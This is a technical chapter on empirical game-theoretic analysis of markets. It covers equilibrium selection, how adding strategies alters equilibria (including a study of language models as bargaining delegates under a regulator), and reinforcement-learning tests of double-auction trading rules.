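A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however much it would earn. If the algorithm started with everyone at 0.5, it would stay there, even though switching to 0.3 earns slightly more in the table. Analysts therefore start with every strategy present and check the regret of the final mixture against the whole set. The process may also cycle instead of converging. Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle among two early versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen, where each program beat one of the others and lost to the third.

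Wellman and colleagues report that replicator dynamics usually works on empirical games, but they recommend keeping other algorithms ready in case it fails. Brinkman used replicator dynamics alongside a method that directly minimises regret. When neither found an equilibrium, he used a slower algorithm that is guaranteed to find one.

### Choosing among several equilibria

Running the algorithm from many starting points often finds more than one equilibrium. The two-bidder auction in the previous section has one equilibrium in which both bidders choose the low-bid class and another in which both choose the middle-bid class. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each bidder chooses the low class with a probability of about 0.89 and the middle class otherwise. At these probabilities the two classes have the same expected payoff, so neither bidder gains by switching.

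An analyst who wants a single prediction needs a rule for choosing among the three equilibria. One rule picks the equilibrium with the largest basin of attraction, which is the set of starting mixtures from which the dynamics lead to that equilibrium. When nobody uses the high class, the process moves to low bids only if more than 89% of the population starts there, and otherwise it moves to middle bids. The middle class has a much larger basin, so this rule selects it and correctly predicts an average bid of half of value.

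Another rule selects the equilibrium with maximum entropy, the one that spreads probability most evenly over the strategies. In this auction it selects the mixed equilibrium, because the other two put all their probability on one class. The average bid would be about a fifth of value, far below the correct half. Any small shift in the population would also push the dynamics away from this mixture.

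Wellman and colleagues describe the maximum-entropy rule as part of a method for ranking strategies. The rule is easiest to justify in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give a player the same payoff and exactly one has the highest entropy. Neither property holds in most market games. The basin rule is also limited, because a large basin makes an equilibrium likely only if traders adapt roughly as the algorithm does and could start anywhere. A real market that has long had low bids may already be inside the smaller basin. A market study that selects one equilibrium should therefore state the rule it used.

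### When the players see only a noisy game

Traders, like the analyst, may have only rough estimates of what each strategy would earn, and these estimates may differ from one trader to another. Kiekintveld and Wellman tested strategy-selection rules against each other to study how players should choose in that situation.

In their experiment, the computer randomly generated a true game for two players, with four strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player received a separate, noisy copy of the payoff table and applied a selection rule to choose a strategy. Both players were then scored using the true game. There were 2,500 games of each of three types: those with unrelated payoffs, those in which the players had the same interests, and those in which one player's gain was the other's loss. To make the noisy copies, the computer either added a normally distributed error, with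 a standard deviation of up to 0.5, to every payoff, or kept the exact payoffs for some of the 16 strategy combinations and replaced the rest with 0.5.

The first test compared two simple rules on the games with unrelated payoffs, excluding 612 that had no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Under the Nash rule, a player found the most stable pure-strategy equilibrium in their noisy copy of the game and played their strategy from it. Under the other rule, a player chose the best response to an opponent who picks strategies completely at random. Without noise, two players using the Nash rule earned about 0.83 each, and one who switched to the other rule earned about 0.67. This advantage shrank as the noise grew. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.2, a player earned more by using the second rule, whichever rule the opponent used.

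Kiekintveld and Wellman then tested three rules that fall between these extremes. Each predicts a spread of possible behaviour by the opponent and plays the best response to it. The first gives every strategy combination some probability, with more for those that have lower regret. The second finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with replicator dynamics and blends it with random play. The third uses a logit equilibrium, in which players choose better strategies more often but sometimes choose worse ones:

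probability of s = exp(λ × payoff to s) / sum of exp(λ × payoff) over all strategies

Each player's payoffs in this formula depend on the opponent's probabilities, which come from the same formula, so the solver has to find both players' probabilities together. When λ is zero, each player chooses every strategy with equal probability. As λ grows, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. If two strategies earn 0.6 and 0.5 and λ is 10, the player chooses the better one 73% of the time.

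They tried about 15 settings of each rule at every noise level, using 12,500 samples per level. They kept the setting that gave players the least incentive to change strategy when both used it. As noise increased, the best setting always predicted a wider spread of behaviour.

In the final contest, these three rules and the one that assumes a random opponent competed on all three types of game with both forms of noise. The logit rule did best. Having both players use it was almost always an equilibrium of the contest, and often the only one. Its lead was largest at moderate noise. With little noise, all three intermediate rules were usually stable, and with a lot of noise every rule chose almost at random. The gains from switching to a better rule were modest, always less than a tenth of the payoff range in the published plots.

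The final contest did not include the plain Nash rule, although two of the other rules were softened versions of it. The result therefore supports logit equilibrium over those versions in small two-player games. The experiment does not show that the same ranking holds in a market with dozens of traders.

Economists introduced logit equilibrium to explain why people in laboratory games depart from Nash equilibrium. One interpretation is that people make mistakes. Kiekintveld and Wellman suggest that people may instead have a good reason to act as the logit model predicts, because predicting a spread of behaviour is a sensible way to deal with uncertain payoffs. This explanation is possible but untested, since their experiment had no human participants.

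They also recommend that analysts of auctions and markets predict a distribution of outcomes instead of a single Nash equilibrium. This is most useful when the traders are uncertain, since an analyst can reduce sampling noise with more runs but can't make real traders better informed. However, a logit prediction is sensitive to the strategy set in a way that a Nash prediction is not. In the example with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, adding a copy of the worse strategy under another name, with payoffs unchanged, lowers the probability of the better strategy from 73% to 58%, although the player has no new way to behave.

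## How adding a strategy changes the equilibrium

Adding a strategy to a game can eliminate a Nash equilibrium, even if nobody uses that strategy in the new equilibrium. This can't happen if the added strategy is only a renamed copy of an existing one.

### Which equilibria carry over

Suppose an analyst solves a game with a small strategy set, then adds strategies without changing the market's rules or the existing payoffs. As the earlier examples showed, an equilibrium of the small game may not be an equilibrium of the larger one. But any equilibrium of the larger game that uses only the old strategies is also an equilibrium of the small game, because the small game gives players no new strategies to switch to.

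Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, calls this property independence of irrelevant strategies. Let G′ be the game that remains after someone removes strategies from G, let S′ be the set of profiles in G′, and let φ(G) be the set of solutions of G. The property is then

S′ ∩ φ(G) ⊆ φ(G′)

Crescenzi proves that, for a broad class of games, Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept with this property and three others. One of the three is that a profile must be a solution if every player in it plays a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other players do. The other two are useful in simulation.

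If a profile is an equilibrium of two games with the same players, it is also an equilibrium of the game that combines their strategy sets. An analyst can therefore test a candidate equilibrium against new strategies one at a time. If it passes every test, it remains an equilibrium when all the new strategies are added together. But these tests can't reveal new equilibria. Two traders might each be willing to adopt a new strategy only if the other does, and the analyst can discover this only by simulating the new strategies against each other.

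The second concerns strictly dominated strategies, which earn less than some particular alternative whatever the other players do. Removing them leaves the equilibria unchanged, as long as the better alternatives stay in the set. In the earlier auction with three bidders, bidding 0.7 of value always earns less than bidding 0.5, so the analyst could drop 0.7 from the three-strategy game without changing the equilibria.

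If the rules stay fixed, any equilibrium that did not exist before must use at least one of the added strategies. An added strategy can also remove existing equilibria, even if nobody uses it.

### From 0.5 to 0.3, one bidder at a time

That auction, from the survey by Wellman and colleagues, also shows that a tiny incentive can lead to a large change. When bidders can offer only 0.5 or 0.7 of what the next good would add to their winnings, everyone offers 0.5 and earns 36.8. The table shows what happens if the analyst adds 0.3 and the bidders switch to it one at a time.

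| Bidders using 0.3 | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 | Gain to the next bidder who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 36.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 51.5 | – | – |

The first bidder to switch gains almost nothing, but the other two now face a weaker rival and each earn 4.1 more. The second bidder then gains 3.8 by switching and the third gains 7.3. Once all three have switched, each earns 51.5, 40% more than before.

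The original prediction had a regret of only about 0.3% of a bidder's payoff in the larger game, but it understated equilibrium earnings by 29%. This is because regret measures the incentive for the first player to switch, not how that incentive changes as others follow. An analyst can check how it changes by simulating the profiles that would result if more players made the same switch, which here means two more rows of the payoff table.

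Even if sampling noise hid a true first gain of −0.1, which would make everyone bidding 0.5 an exact equilibrium, that equilibrium would be very fragile. If each rival uses 0.3 with probability x and 0.5 otherwise, a bidder's advantage from using 0.3 is

7.3x² + 2 × 3.8x(1 − x) − 0.1(1 − x)²

This is positive for any x above about 0.013, so a bidder who thought that each rival had a 2% chance of trying 0.3 would do better to try it too. The sign of that 0.1 determines whether the profile counts as an equilibrium, but the profile is a poor prediction of where bidders would end up in either case.

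By contrast, everyone bidding 0.3 is still an equilibrium after 0.4 is added, because a lone bidder who switches to 0.4 loses about 1. The switch also lowers the other two bidders' earnings to 47.2. To rule out a second equilibrium that uses 0.4, the analyst would need the payoffs when two or three bidders use it.

### When a new option makes everyone worse off

In the three-bidder auction, all the bidders gained from having 0.3 as an option. Wellman and colleagues also simulated the auction with five bidders, where an added option can leave every bidder worse off. If the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium, because each bidder earns 37.6 and one who switched to 0.7 would earn only 26.7.

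When the analyst adds 0.5, the first bidder to switch earns 39.2, a gain of 1.6, while the other four fall to 32.0. One of those four can then raise its payoff to 36.3 by also switching, and the remaining three fall to 26.1. After two switches, all five bidders earn less than they did before 0.5 was added. Wellman and colleagues print only eight of the table's 21 rows, so their figures don't show where the switching would end.

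The best-known example of a harmful option comes from road traffic. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is a translation of a paper that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in German in 1968. In its main example, drivers choose between two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a long road. The narrow road takes, say, 10 minutes per unit of traffic, and the long road takes 50 minutes plus one minute per unit. With six units of traffic, three take each route, and everyone's journey lasts 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

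A planner then builds a connecting road, which takes 10 minutes plus one per unit of traffic and lets drivers use both narrow roads while avoiding both long ones. The first driver to use it takes only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow until each of the three routes carries two units. Each narrow road then carries four units and takes 40 minutes. All three routes take 92 minutes (40 + 52 on the old ones and 40 + 12 + 40 on the new one), so no driver can save time by switching, but every journey is nine minutes longer than before.

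Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report that the new road in this example does harm only when total traffic is between 2.58 and 8.89 units. With less traffic the road saves time, and with more traffic nobody uses it. They also describe traffic improving after street closures in Stuttgart, New York and Seoul. These cases are weak evidence for the theory, because many of the accounts come from the popular press and nobody could hold the number of drivers constant.

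In equilibrium, a third of Braess's drivers use the new road. A new option can do harm even when nobody uses it, as this made-up market shows. Two dealers can each post quotes on an exchange or stay out and earn a guaranteed 3. If both post quotes, they trade with each other and earn 5 each. A dealer who posts quotes alone earns nothing. The third strategy is sniping, or using fast software to trade against the other dealer's out-of-date quotes. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the dealer choosing the row.

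| | Quote | Stay out | Snipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 5, 5 | 0, 3 | 0, 6 |
| Stay out | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Snipe | 6, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Without sniping, both dealers posting quotes is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out. When the analyst adds sniping, it earns more than quoting, whatever the other dealer does, so neither dealer will post quotes. But if nobody posts quotes, a sniper earns only 1 and would do better to stay out. The only equilibrium left is for both dealers to stay out. Each then earns 3, which is 2 less than in the old equilibrium where both posted quotes, even though nobody snipes.

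Dropping a strategy saves computing time, but it can change the predicted equilibrium even if the strategy has zero probability there. In this game, dropping sniping would bring back the prediction that both dealers post quotes. Analysts can safely drop quoting, because sniping strictly dominates it.

Samuelson (1990), in *Strategy additions and equilibrium selection*, proved that for any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, adding at most one strategy per player, with suitable payoffs, can make that equilibrium the only outcome left after players repeatedly discard dominated strategies. The chosen equilibrium may be bad for every player, as it is for the dealers.

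Adding strategies can also determine which player does better. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) starts with a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They get 3 and 2 from one outcome, 2 and 3 from the other, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. The paper then adds one strategy for each player.

| | Left | Right | New |
|---|---|---|---|
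| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| New | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

The row player now earns more from New than from Bottom whatever the column player does, and the column player earns more from New than from Right. Once Bottom and Right are eliminated, the row player earns more from Top than from New, and the column player earns more from Left than from New. Only the outcome that favours the row player remains, and neither player uses New in it. The mirror-image construction would leave only the outcome that favours the column player. Govindan and colleagues show that additions of this kind can isolate any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who switched strategies alone would earn less.

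These theorems don't show how often such additions occur in practice, because the theorist can choose whatever payoffs make the construction work. In a simulated market, the payoffs to a new trading rule follow from the rules of the exchange and the behaviour of the other traders.

### Thirteen language models and a regulator

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, tried to measure how often this happens with strategies that nobody had designed for the purpose, namely 13 large language models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to deal with the other side on their behalf, so the empirical game is a meta-game.

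The payoffs come from GLEE, a benchmark introduced in 2024 in which language models play two-player economic games by exchanging offers and messages. The data cover about 80,100 games and 587,000 decisions, in three families of games:

- In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Delay reduces its value, and both get nothing if they never agree.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller who value a good differently try to agree on a price.
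- In persuasion, a seller sends messages about the quality of a product, and the buyer decides whether to buy it.

A regulator chooses the rules. In bargaining, for example, the rules specify whether the players have complete information, whether they may send free-form messages along with their offers, and whether there is a 12-round limit. There are eight possible sets of rules for bargaining, twelve for negotiation and eight for persuasion. For each set of rules, Shapira and his co-authors compute the equilibrium choice of models, and the regulator picks the rules that give the highest score for either fairness or efficiency. In bargaining, an agreement that gives one player a share p has a fairness of

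1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

An equal split scores 1 and a 60:40 split scores 0.96. Efficiency measures how much of the possible gain the players achieve, for example by agreeing quickly.

A "release" adds one model to the set available to both players, and the regulator then chooses the rules again. The analysis covers every starting set of at least two models and every model that could join it. Any of the 13 models can be the one added, and the other twelve form 4,096 possible subsets. Excluding the 169 cases that start with fewer than two models leaves 53,079 comparisons for each family of games and each of the regulator's two aims.

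The main example is a bargaining game with a regulator who wants fairness. At first, the available models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B. Alice then introduces Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | Before the release | After it, under the old rules | After it, under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Bob's model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
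| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and take a larger share. The regulator changes the rules to give the players complete information because this produces a fairer result. Neither player then uses the new model, but Alice's payoff has risen by 0.03 and Bob's has fallen by 0.04. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. They count a release as an instance when the regulator changes the rules, the players' payoffs move in opposite directions, and neither player uses the new model in the final equilibrium.

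The example is consistent with the principle that an unused strategy can't create an equilibrium, because that principle assumes fixed rules. Under the complete-information rules, Alice using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Bob using Gemini 2.0 Flash was already an equilibrium before the release, but the regulator had no reason to choose those rules while the old ones scored 1.000. The regulator's response doesn't make Bob worse off, since he would have earned only 0.40 if the rules had stayed the same.

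Across all the comparisons, the effect accounts for up to roughly 30% of the cases in which one player gained and the other lost. The regulator's old rules were no longer the best available after 43% to 53% of releases, depending on the game and the aim.

New models often improved the score when the regulator wanted efficiency but frequently lowered it when the aim was fairness. Improvements typically came when at least one player used the new model, while declines were strongly associated with models that nobody used. Logic alone explains some of this pattern. Suppose each set of rules has only one equilibrium, and nobody uses the new model in the final outcome. That outcome was already available to the regulator before the release, and the regulator had chosen something at least as good, so an unused model can never raise the score.

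### Letting the regulator ban models

Shapira and colleagues then let the regulator ban a limited number of models as well as choose the rules. A single ban made the effect more common in all six combinations of game and aim, though one might expect bans to protect the players. They report exact rates for three of the combinations, again as a share of the opposing payoff shifts.

| Game and aim | No bans | One ban allowed |
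|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

They attribute the increase to the larger number of options. In bargaining with seven available models, the regulator has eight choices when no bans are allowed and 792 when up to four are allowed, so the best choices before and after a release are more likely to differ. The rate eventually falls as more bans are permitted, because the regulator can remove most of the models that would cause trouble under particular rules. In persuasion with an efficiency aim, the effect persisted even when the regulator could ban nearly every model.

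In the example with Alice and Bob, the regulator could restore a fairness of 1.000 with one ban, by excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro and keeping the old rules. But a regulator that is already using its only ban on another model can exclude the new model only by letting the other one back in, and the best compromise may involve different rules.

In this game the regulator can always choose not to ban a model, so its score with bans available is at least as high as without them. The higher rates therefore don't mean that a power to ban models makes markets less fair. The increase may be partly due to the definition. The three criteria, as Shapira and colleagues state them, would also cover a case in which the regulator bans the new model and changes the rules at the same time, because nobody can use a banned model.

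### Weak points in the evidence

The most recent of the 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, date from early 2025, and later models may bargain quite differently. The order of release is also hypothetical. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the "new" model in the main example, came out before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if every model had stayed available after its release, at most 11 of the 53,079 comparisons would match actual releases, one for each model from the third to the thirteenth. The paper's title mentions manipulation, but the analysis doesn't include anyone deciding whether to release a model. The results show that a release could benefit one side, but not that anyone would plan it.

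The large number of comparisons also makes the results look more precise than they are. Shapira and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals narrower than two percentage points for their main frequencies, but all the comparisons for one family of games reuse the same payoff tables, so one wrong payoff can affect thousands of comparisons. The 13 models can be assigned to the two players in 169 ways, and the three families have 28 sets of rules in total, so the data contain an average of about 17 games for each combination. In the main example, the regulator changes the rules to raise fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. For a single agreement, that is the difference between a 58:42 split and a 55:45 split, and an average over 17 games could easily be off by that much. Repeating the whole analysis on resampled games would show how many of the reported shifts still appear.

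For each set of rules, Shapira and colleagues average the regulator's score and the players' payoffs over all the equilibria they find. When a game has several equilibria, this averaging can also produce opposing payoff shifts that have nothing to do with a regulator. In the coordination game above, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which the earlier version of the paper used, finds the two coordinated outcomes but not the equilibrium in which both players randomise. The average payoff is 2.5 for each player. After the two additions, only one outcome is left, with payoffs of 3 and 2. One player appears to gain 0.5 and the other to lose 0.5, although the rules haven't changed, nobody uses the new strategies, and the players may have been at the 3, 2 outcome all along.

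A Poisoned Apple case also requires the regulator to change the rules. But the regulator ranks the rules by averages too, so the disappearance of one equilibrium could cause that change. Separate results for the comparisons in which every set of rules has a single equilibrium would show how much of the effect depends on averaging.

The earlier version of the paper gave the same payoffs for the main example but described different rules, with the regulator prohibiting messages instead of keeping them. Its formula for estimating payoffs added one number for the rules and another for the pair of models. Taken literally, that formula makes the payoff gap between any two models the same under all rules, so the equilibrium would never depend on the rules and no release could change which rules scored best. The current version describes payoffs aggregated from the games that each pair of models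 played under each set of rules, which allows a release to change which rules score best.

The hypothetical regulator knows every payoff, works out the equilibrium for every set of rules, and changes the rules for any improvement, however small. A regulator who required a fairness gain of at least 0.02 would have left the rules alone in the main example, and Bob would have ended up with 0.40. The fairness measure also gives a failed bargain a perfect score of 1 because both sides get nothing, so a regulator who followed it strictly could prefer rules under which the players often fail to agree.

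Shapira and colleagues describe their results as controlled evidence and don't claim that the effect has occurred in a real market. They also list what their model leaves out, including markets with many participants, learning over time and regulators with incomplete information. They found opposing shifts with an unused language model in a payoff table built from language models' recorded play, whereas earlier examples mostly came from theorists who chose the payoffs themselves. This is their strongest result, and it deserves much more confidence than the exact percentages.

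This strategy set is still narrow because the meta-game treats each model as a single strategy, although a person who delegates to a model can also tell it how to bargain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told to hold out for 60% is a different strategy from the same model told to settle quickly. With ten sets of instructions for each of the thirteen models, Alice and Bob would each have 130 strategies, which makes 16,900 pairings to simulate under each set of rules instead of 169.

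## Testing an equilibrium against strategies left out: double auctions

Since an analyst can't simulate every strategy left out of the set, they can use a learning algorithm to search many of them. The analyst has every trader but one play the predicted equilibrium and trains the remaining trader to earn as much as it can.

### What a gain proves, and what a failure leaves open

Once the analyst has fixed the other traders' strategies, the game becomes a decision problem for a single trader. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that pay, can then search for a good response. The analyst measures

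gain = u(learned strategy, others at σ) − u(σ, others at σ)

where σ is the equilibrium strategy and u is the average payoff in the simulator. A positive gain refutes the equilibrium, because the learned strategy is one that a trader could use. Its size is a lower bound on the regret of σ in the underlying game. A better learner might find a larger gain, but it can't make this one go away. The analyst does have to rule out luck, since the best-looking of many trained policies probably had favourable random draws, and so must measure the gain again on new runs.

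A learner that finds no gain provides much weaker evidence. There may be no better strategy, or the learner may have trained too briefly, observed too little of the market, or been unable to represent a better strategy. Mason Wright's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* argues that failing to find a gain counts as evidence only if the same learner has already beaten profiles that were not equilibria.

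Wright ran that control in three versions of the study's simulated stock market. His learners improved on profiles that were not equilibria. They also beat the equilibrium profiles when he let them choose whether to buy or sell, which a coin toss determined for everyone else. Under the same rules as the others, their payoffs levelled off at or near the equilibrium payoff. He concluded that the equilibria probably had negligible regret. But the control shows only that the learners could find some gains, and they could still have missed smaller ones. Two years later, in a similar market, Wright and his adviser Michael Wellman found a gain every time they looked for one.

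### Zero-intelligence traders

The equilibria in both studies consist of zero-intelligence traders, which quote prices at random within limits. Gode and Sunder introduced them in 1993 to show that a double auction could allocate goods efficiently even with very simple traders. Many later studies used them because they are easy to simulate and reproduce some patterns of real markets.

In the version that Wright and Wellman used, a trader draws the profit it will demand, called its surplus, from a fixed range. If a share is worth 105 to a buyer that draws a surplus of 6, the buyer would normally bid 99 and wait. The rule also has an acceptance threshold, which is the fraction of the demanded surplus that the trader will accept for an immediate trade. Suppose the lowest ask is 101, so buying now gives a surplus of 4. The buyer takes the trade if its threshold is one half, because it then needs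 only 3. If the threshold is 1, it needs the full 6 and posts its bid at 99 instead.

The threshold gives an otherwise rigid rule a limited way to respond to the market. It turned out to matter a great deal.

### Ten rules, 101 strategy sets

Wright and Wellman simulated 16 traders and a market maker over 2,000 time steps. Each trader arrived about 24 times, and each time a coin toss determined whether it would buy or sell. A trader's value for a share had a common part, which drifted randomly around a long-run average, and a private part, which fell as the trader acquired more shares.

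The full strategy set had ten zero-intelligence rules. In eight of them, the demanded surplus was drawn from a narrow range centred on 100, 150, 200, 300, 400 (two rules), 500 or 1,000. In the other two, it was drawn from wide ranges, 0 to 450 and 0 to 600. Every rule had a threshold of one half except one of the two centred on 400, which had a threshold of 1.

Wright and Wellman solved the game for 101 strategy sets to see how the size of the set affects the prediction. They used each of the ten rules on its own, 30 random sets each of two, five and eight rules, and the full set of ten. These produced only 20 distinct equilibria. They found the equilibria with player reduction but tested them in the full market, so they could also detect errors caused by the reduction.

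Against each equilibrium they trained one trader by Q-learning. This method keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and updates an entry after each try:

new estimate = (1 − ρ) × old estimate + ρ × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here ρ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The learner trained for a million simulated sessions and chose a random action 10% of the time to keep exploring.

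The learner could see whether it had to buy or sell, how much it would earn by trading immediately, its private value for the next share, how favourable recent prices had been, and how long ago the last trade took place. Each of the last four signals had three levels, which gives 2 × 3⁴ = 162 situations. In each situation the learner picked one of the same ten rules. That makes 10¹⁶² possible policies, including those that use a single rule throughout, but no policy could do more than switch between the ten rules.

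### A small gain every time

The learner beat all 20 equilibria. Wright and Wellman replayed each apparent winner for a million sessions, and in every case the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its payoff was above the equilibrium payoff.

The gains shrank as the strategy set grew, except that the average rose slightly from 4.4 for sets of eight rules to 4.7 for the full set, which may be noise. In one equilibrium of the full set, everyone demanded about 400 with a threshold of one half and earned 461.8. The learner earned 468.1 against them, 1.4% more.

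Much of the improvement from larger sets probably comes from that one rule. If everyone uses it, the result is still an equilibrium in every smaller set that contains the rule. An analyst who happened to include it in a set of two would have done as well as one with all ten. A random set of two contains the rule 20% of the time, and a random set of eight 80% of the time. The paper's statistical tests count an equilibrium once for each set in which it appears, so they overstate how well 20 distinct equilibria support the trend.

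Adding more fixed rules also couldn't remove the whole gain. The learner beat the best fixed rule by about 3.5 on average, and this margin stayed roughly constant however many rules the set contained. The margin comes from responding to the market, which the fixed rules could do only through their acceptance thresholds.

The learned policies were broadly similar to the equilibrium. Ten policies trained against the rule at 400 demanded 379 on average. They demanded less than the others at 56% of arrivals, the same at 19% and more at 25%, mostly when the current quote or recent prices were favourable.

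### Taking away one feature

Wright and Wellman then removed early acceptance from the strategy set. The other traders kept the same surplus ranges but now used a threshold of 1, so they accepted a quote only if it gave them all the surplus they demanded. This made two of the ten rules identical, leaving nine.

In the new equilibrium, every trader demanded about 200, roughly half the average of 390 or 400 in the equilibria of the original set. The exchange, the traders' values and the number of arrivals were unchanged. The predicted demand fell because the analyst included one simple feature.

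A high demand is less risky for a trader who can still accept a good quote. Without early acceptance, a trader who demands 400 must either find a quote worth 400 or wait for someone to take its order, so it may miss many profitable trades that a lower demand would make more likely.

The two predictions agree on which quotes traders will accept. A trader who demands 400 with a threshold of one half will accept any quote worth at least 200, and so will a trader who demands 200 with a threshold of 1. But the orders they leave in the book have different prices. The choice of strategy set might therefore make little difference to a study of how much profit traders will accept immediately, but could greatly change the results of a study of the gap between posted bids and asks.

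The learner's gain averaged 10.9 over three training runs, more than twice the 4.7 in the original game. Wright and Wellman conclude that early acceptance had already given the simple traders much of the benefit of adapting. That is plausible, but the learner kept its original ten rules, so it could still accept quotes early when no other trader could. Some of its gain may therefore come from early acceptance alone rather than from reading market signals. Testing each of the original ten rules against the new equilibrium would separate the two effects.

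As in the earlier auction with three bidders, regret is low here even though the predicted behaviour is far off. If payoffs stayed near 460, a gain of 10.9 is only about 2%, which many analysts would accept as a good approximation, but traders with one more option would have demanded twice as much.

### Stronger rules, and the search for a best one

Zero-intelligence traders are an easy target, so it matters whether learners can also beat better rules. Three came out of a long competition to write the best trading program:

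- ZIP (1997) starts from zero intelligence and raises or lowers its profit margin after seeing how orders fare.
- GDX (2002) uses recent orders to estimate the chance that each price will lead to a trade, and picks the price with the best expected profit.
- AA (2006) estimates the price at which supply equals demand and adjusts how aggressively it bids.

Schvartzman and Wellman tested rules of this kind in 2009, in *Stronger CDA Strategies through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. Using Q-learning, they found profitable deviations from profiles of zero-intelligence traders and also from profiles of the more sophisticated ZIP and GDX traders. They added the learned strategies to the set until Q-learning found no more profitable deviations. According to a University of Michigan press release on the study, *Game theory and machine learning offer better bidding strategies*,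 the final equilibrium was more stable and contained stronger strategies than any found before.

Other researchers were ranking the programs, and by 2008 the accepted order was AA first, then GDX, ZIP and plain zero intelligence. Many of the comparisons behind this ranking split a market evenly between two programs and checked which side earned more, which doesn't show whether a trader would earn more by switching programs. In the three-bidder auction, for example, two bidders who offer 0.5 of their value each earn more than the third bidder, who offers 0.3, yet either of them would earn more by switching to 0.3.

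Researchers at IBM had also used a more relevant design, in which one trader switches to a different program while the others keep theirs. This is the same as the learned-deviation test, except that the deviating trader uses an existing program instead of learning a strategy.

In *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, Snashall and Cliff (2019) tested AA in more than a million market sessions, compared with fewer than 30,000 in the original work. They put four programs in each market and averaged over every possible mix. In each of nine markets with sudden or continuous price changes, GDX captured more of the available profit than AA. In simpler markets with a steady equilibrium price, the order depended on the other programs present. With ZIP among them, AA led GDX by 99.7% to 98.9% when all traders received their orders at the same time. When plain zero intelligence replaced ZIP,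 with AA and GDX unchanged, GDX led by 95.8% to 95.1%. Both margins are small.

A year later, *Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) used the same simulator with only two programs at a time and found AA ahead of GDX again. AA won 60% of sessions when the equilibrium price was steady and 81% when it moved. The earlier paper measured average profit captured rather than sessions won, so the presence of other programs may not be the only reason for the reversal. Together the papers support the claim that AA isn't always best, but not that GDX is better.

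### A trader that gives its profit away

Cliff and Rollins also changed the simulator. In older simulators, the market paused while each program calculated its next order, so a slow program was at no disadvantage. In their new one, all programs run in parallel and the market keeps moving while they calculate. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020), their earlier study with the parallel simulator, had already reversed three of four pairwise results.

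They added two very simple programs. Shaver improves on the best price in the book by one cent whenever it can do so without a loss. Giveaway always quotes its limit, the worst price at which it may trade. The full comparison took 1.14 million sessions, each with 20 buyers and 20 sellers. The table shows how often GDX traders earned more on average than their opponents.

| Opponent of GDX | One at a time, steady price | Parallel, steady price | Parallel, moving price |
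|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 83% | 45% | 26% |
| Giveaway | 65% | 41% | 29% |
| Zero intelligence | 72% | 56% | 46% |
| AA | 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Shaver | 40% | 79% | 86% |

In the most realistic of these settings, with parallel trading and a moving price, each of the six programs lost to at least one other. Giveaway beat GDX, ZIP and zero intelligence.

Giveaway makes a profit because a new order that crosses the spread trades at the price of the waiting order. If a buyer's limit is 105 and the lowest ask is 100, it bids 105, buys at 100 and makes 5. It earns nothing when another trader accepts an order it left in the book, but it never misses a profitable quote by holding out for more. In Wright and Wellman's terms, it is a zero-intelligence trader that demands a surplus of zero, which makes it the extreme case of early acceptance.

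Slow calculation is an obvious explanation for GDX's losses, but it can't be the only one, because GDX did better against AA and Shaver when trading was parallel. Snashall and Cliff had measured GDX's response time at about 78 microseconds, compared with 5 or 6 for AA and ZIP, although they had written their version of GDX to be readable rather than fast.

A learned-deviation test would not have revealed this problem, because a learner trained in a simulator that pauses for every calculation can only find strategies that work in a market that pauses too. Analysts have to check the simulator's timing separately from the strategy set.

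### Deep learning finds larger gains

Wright and Wellman's learner distinguished only 162 market situations and had no memory of earlier ones. Mascioli, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with a recurrent neural network, which retains information from one arrival to the next. Its inputs included the time remaining, the best bid and ask, and the trader's own holdings and private values. It chose the surplus to demand and the acceptance threshold, each from 21 levels. They kept 24 traders at their zero-intelligence equilibrium settings and trained the 25th for three million sessions in each of three markets.

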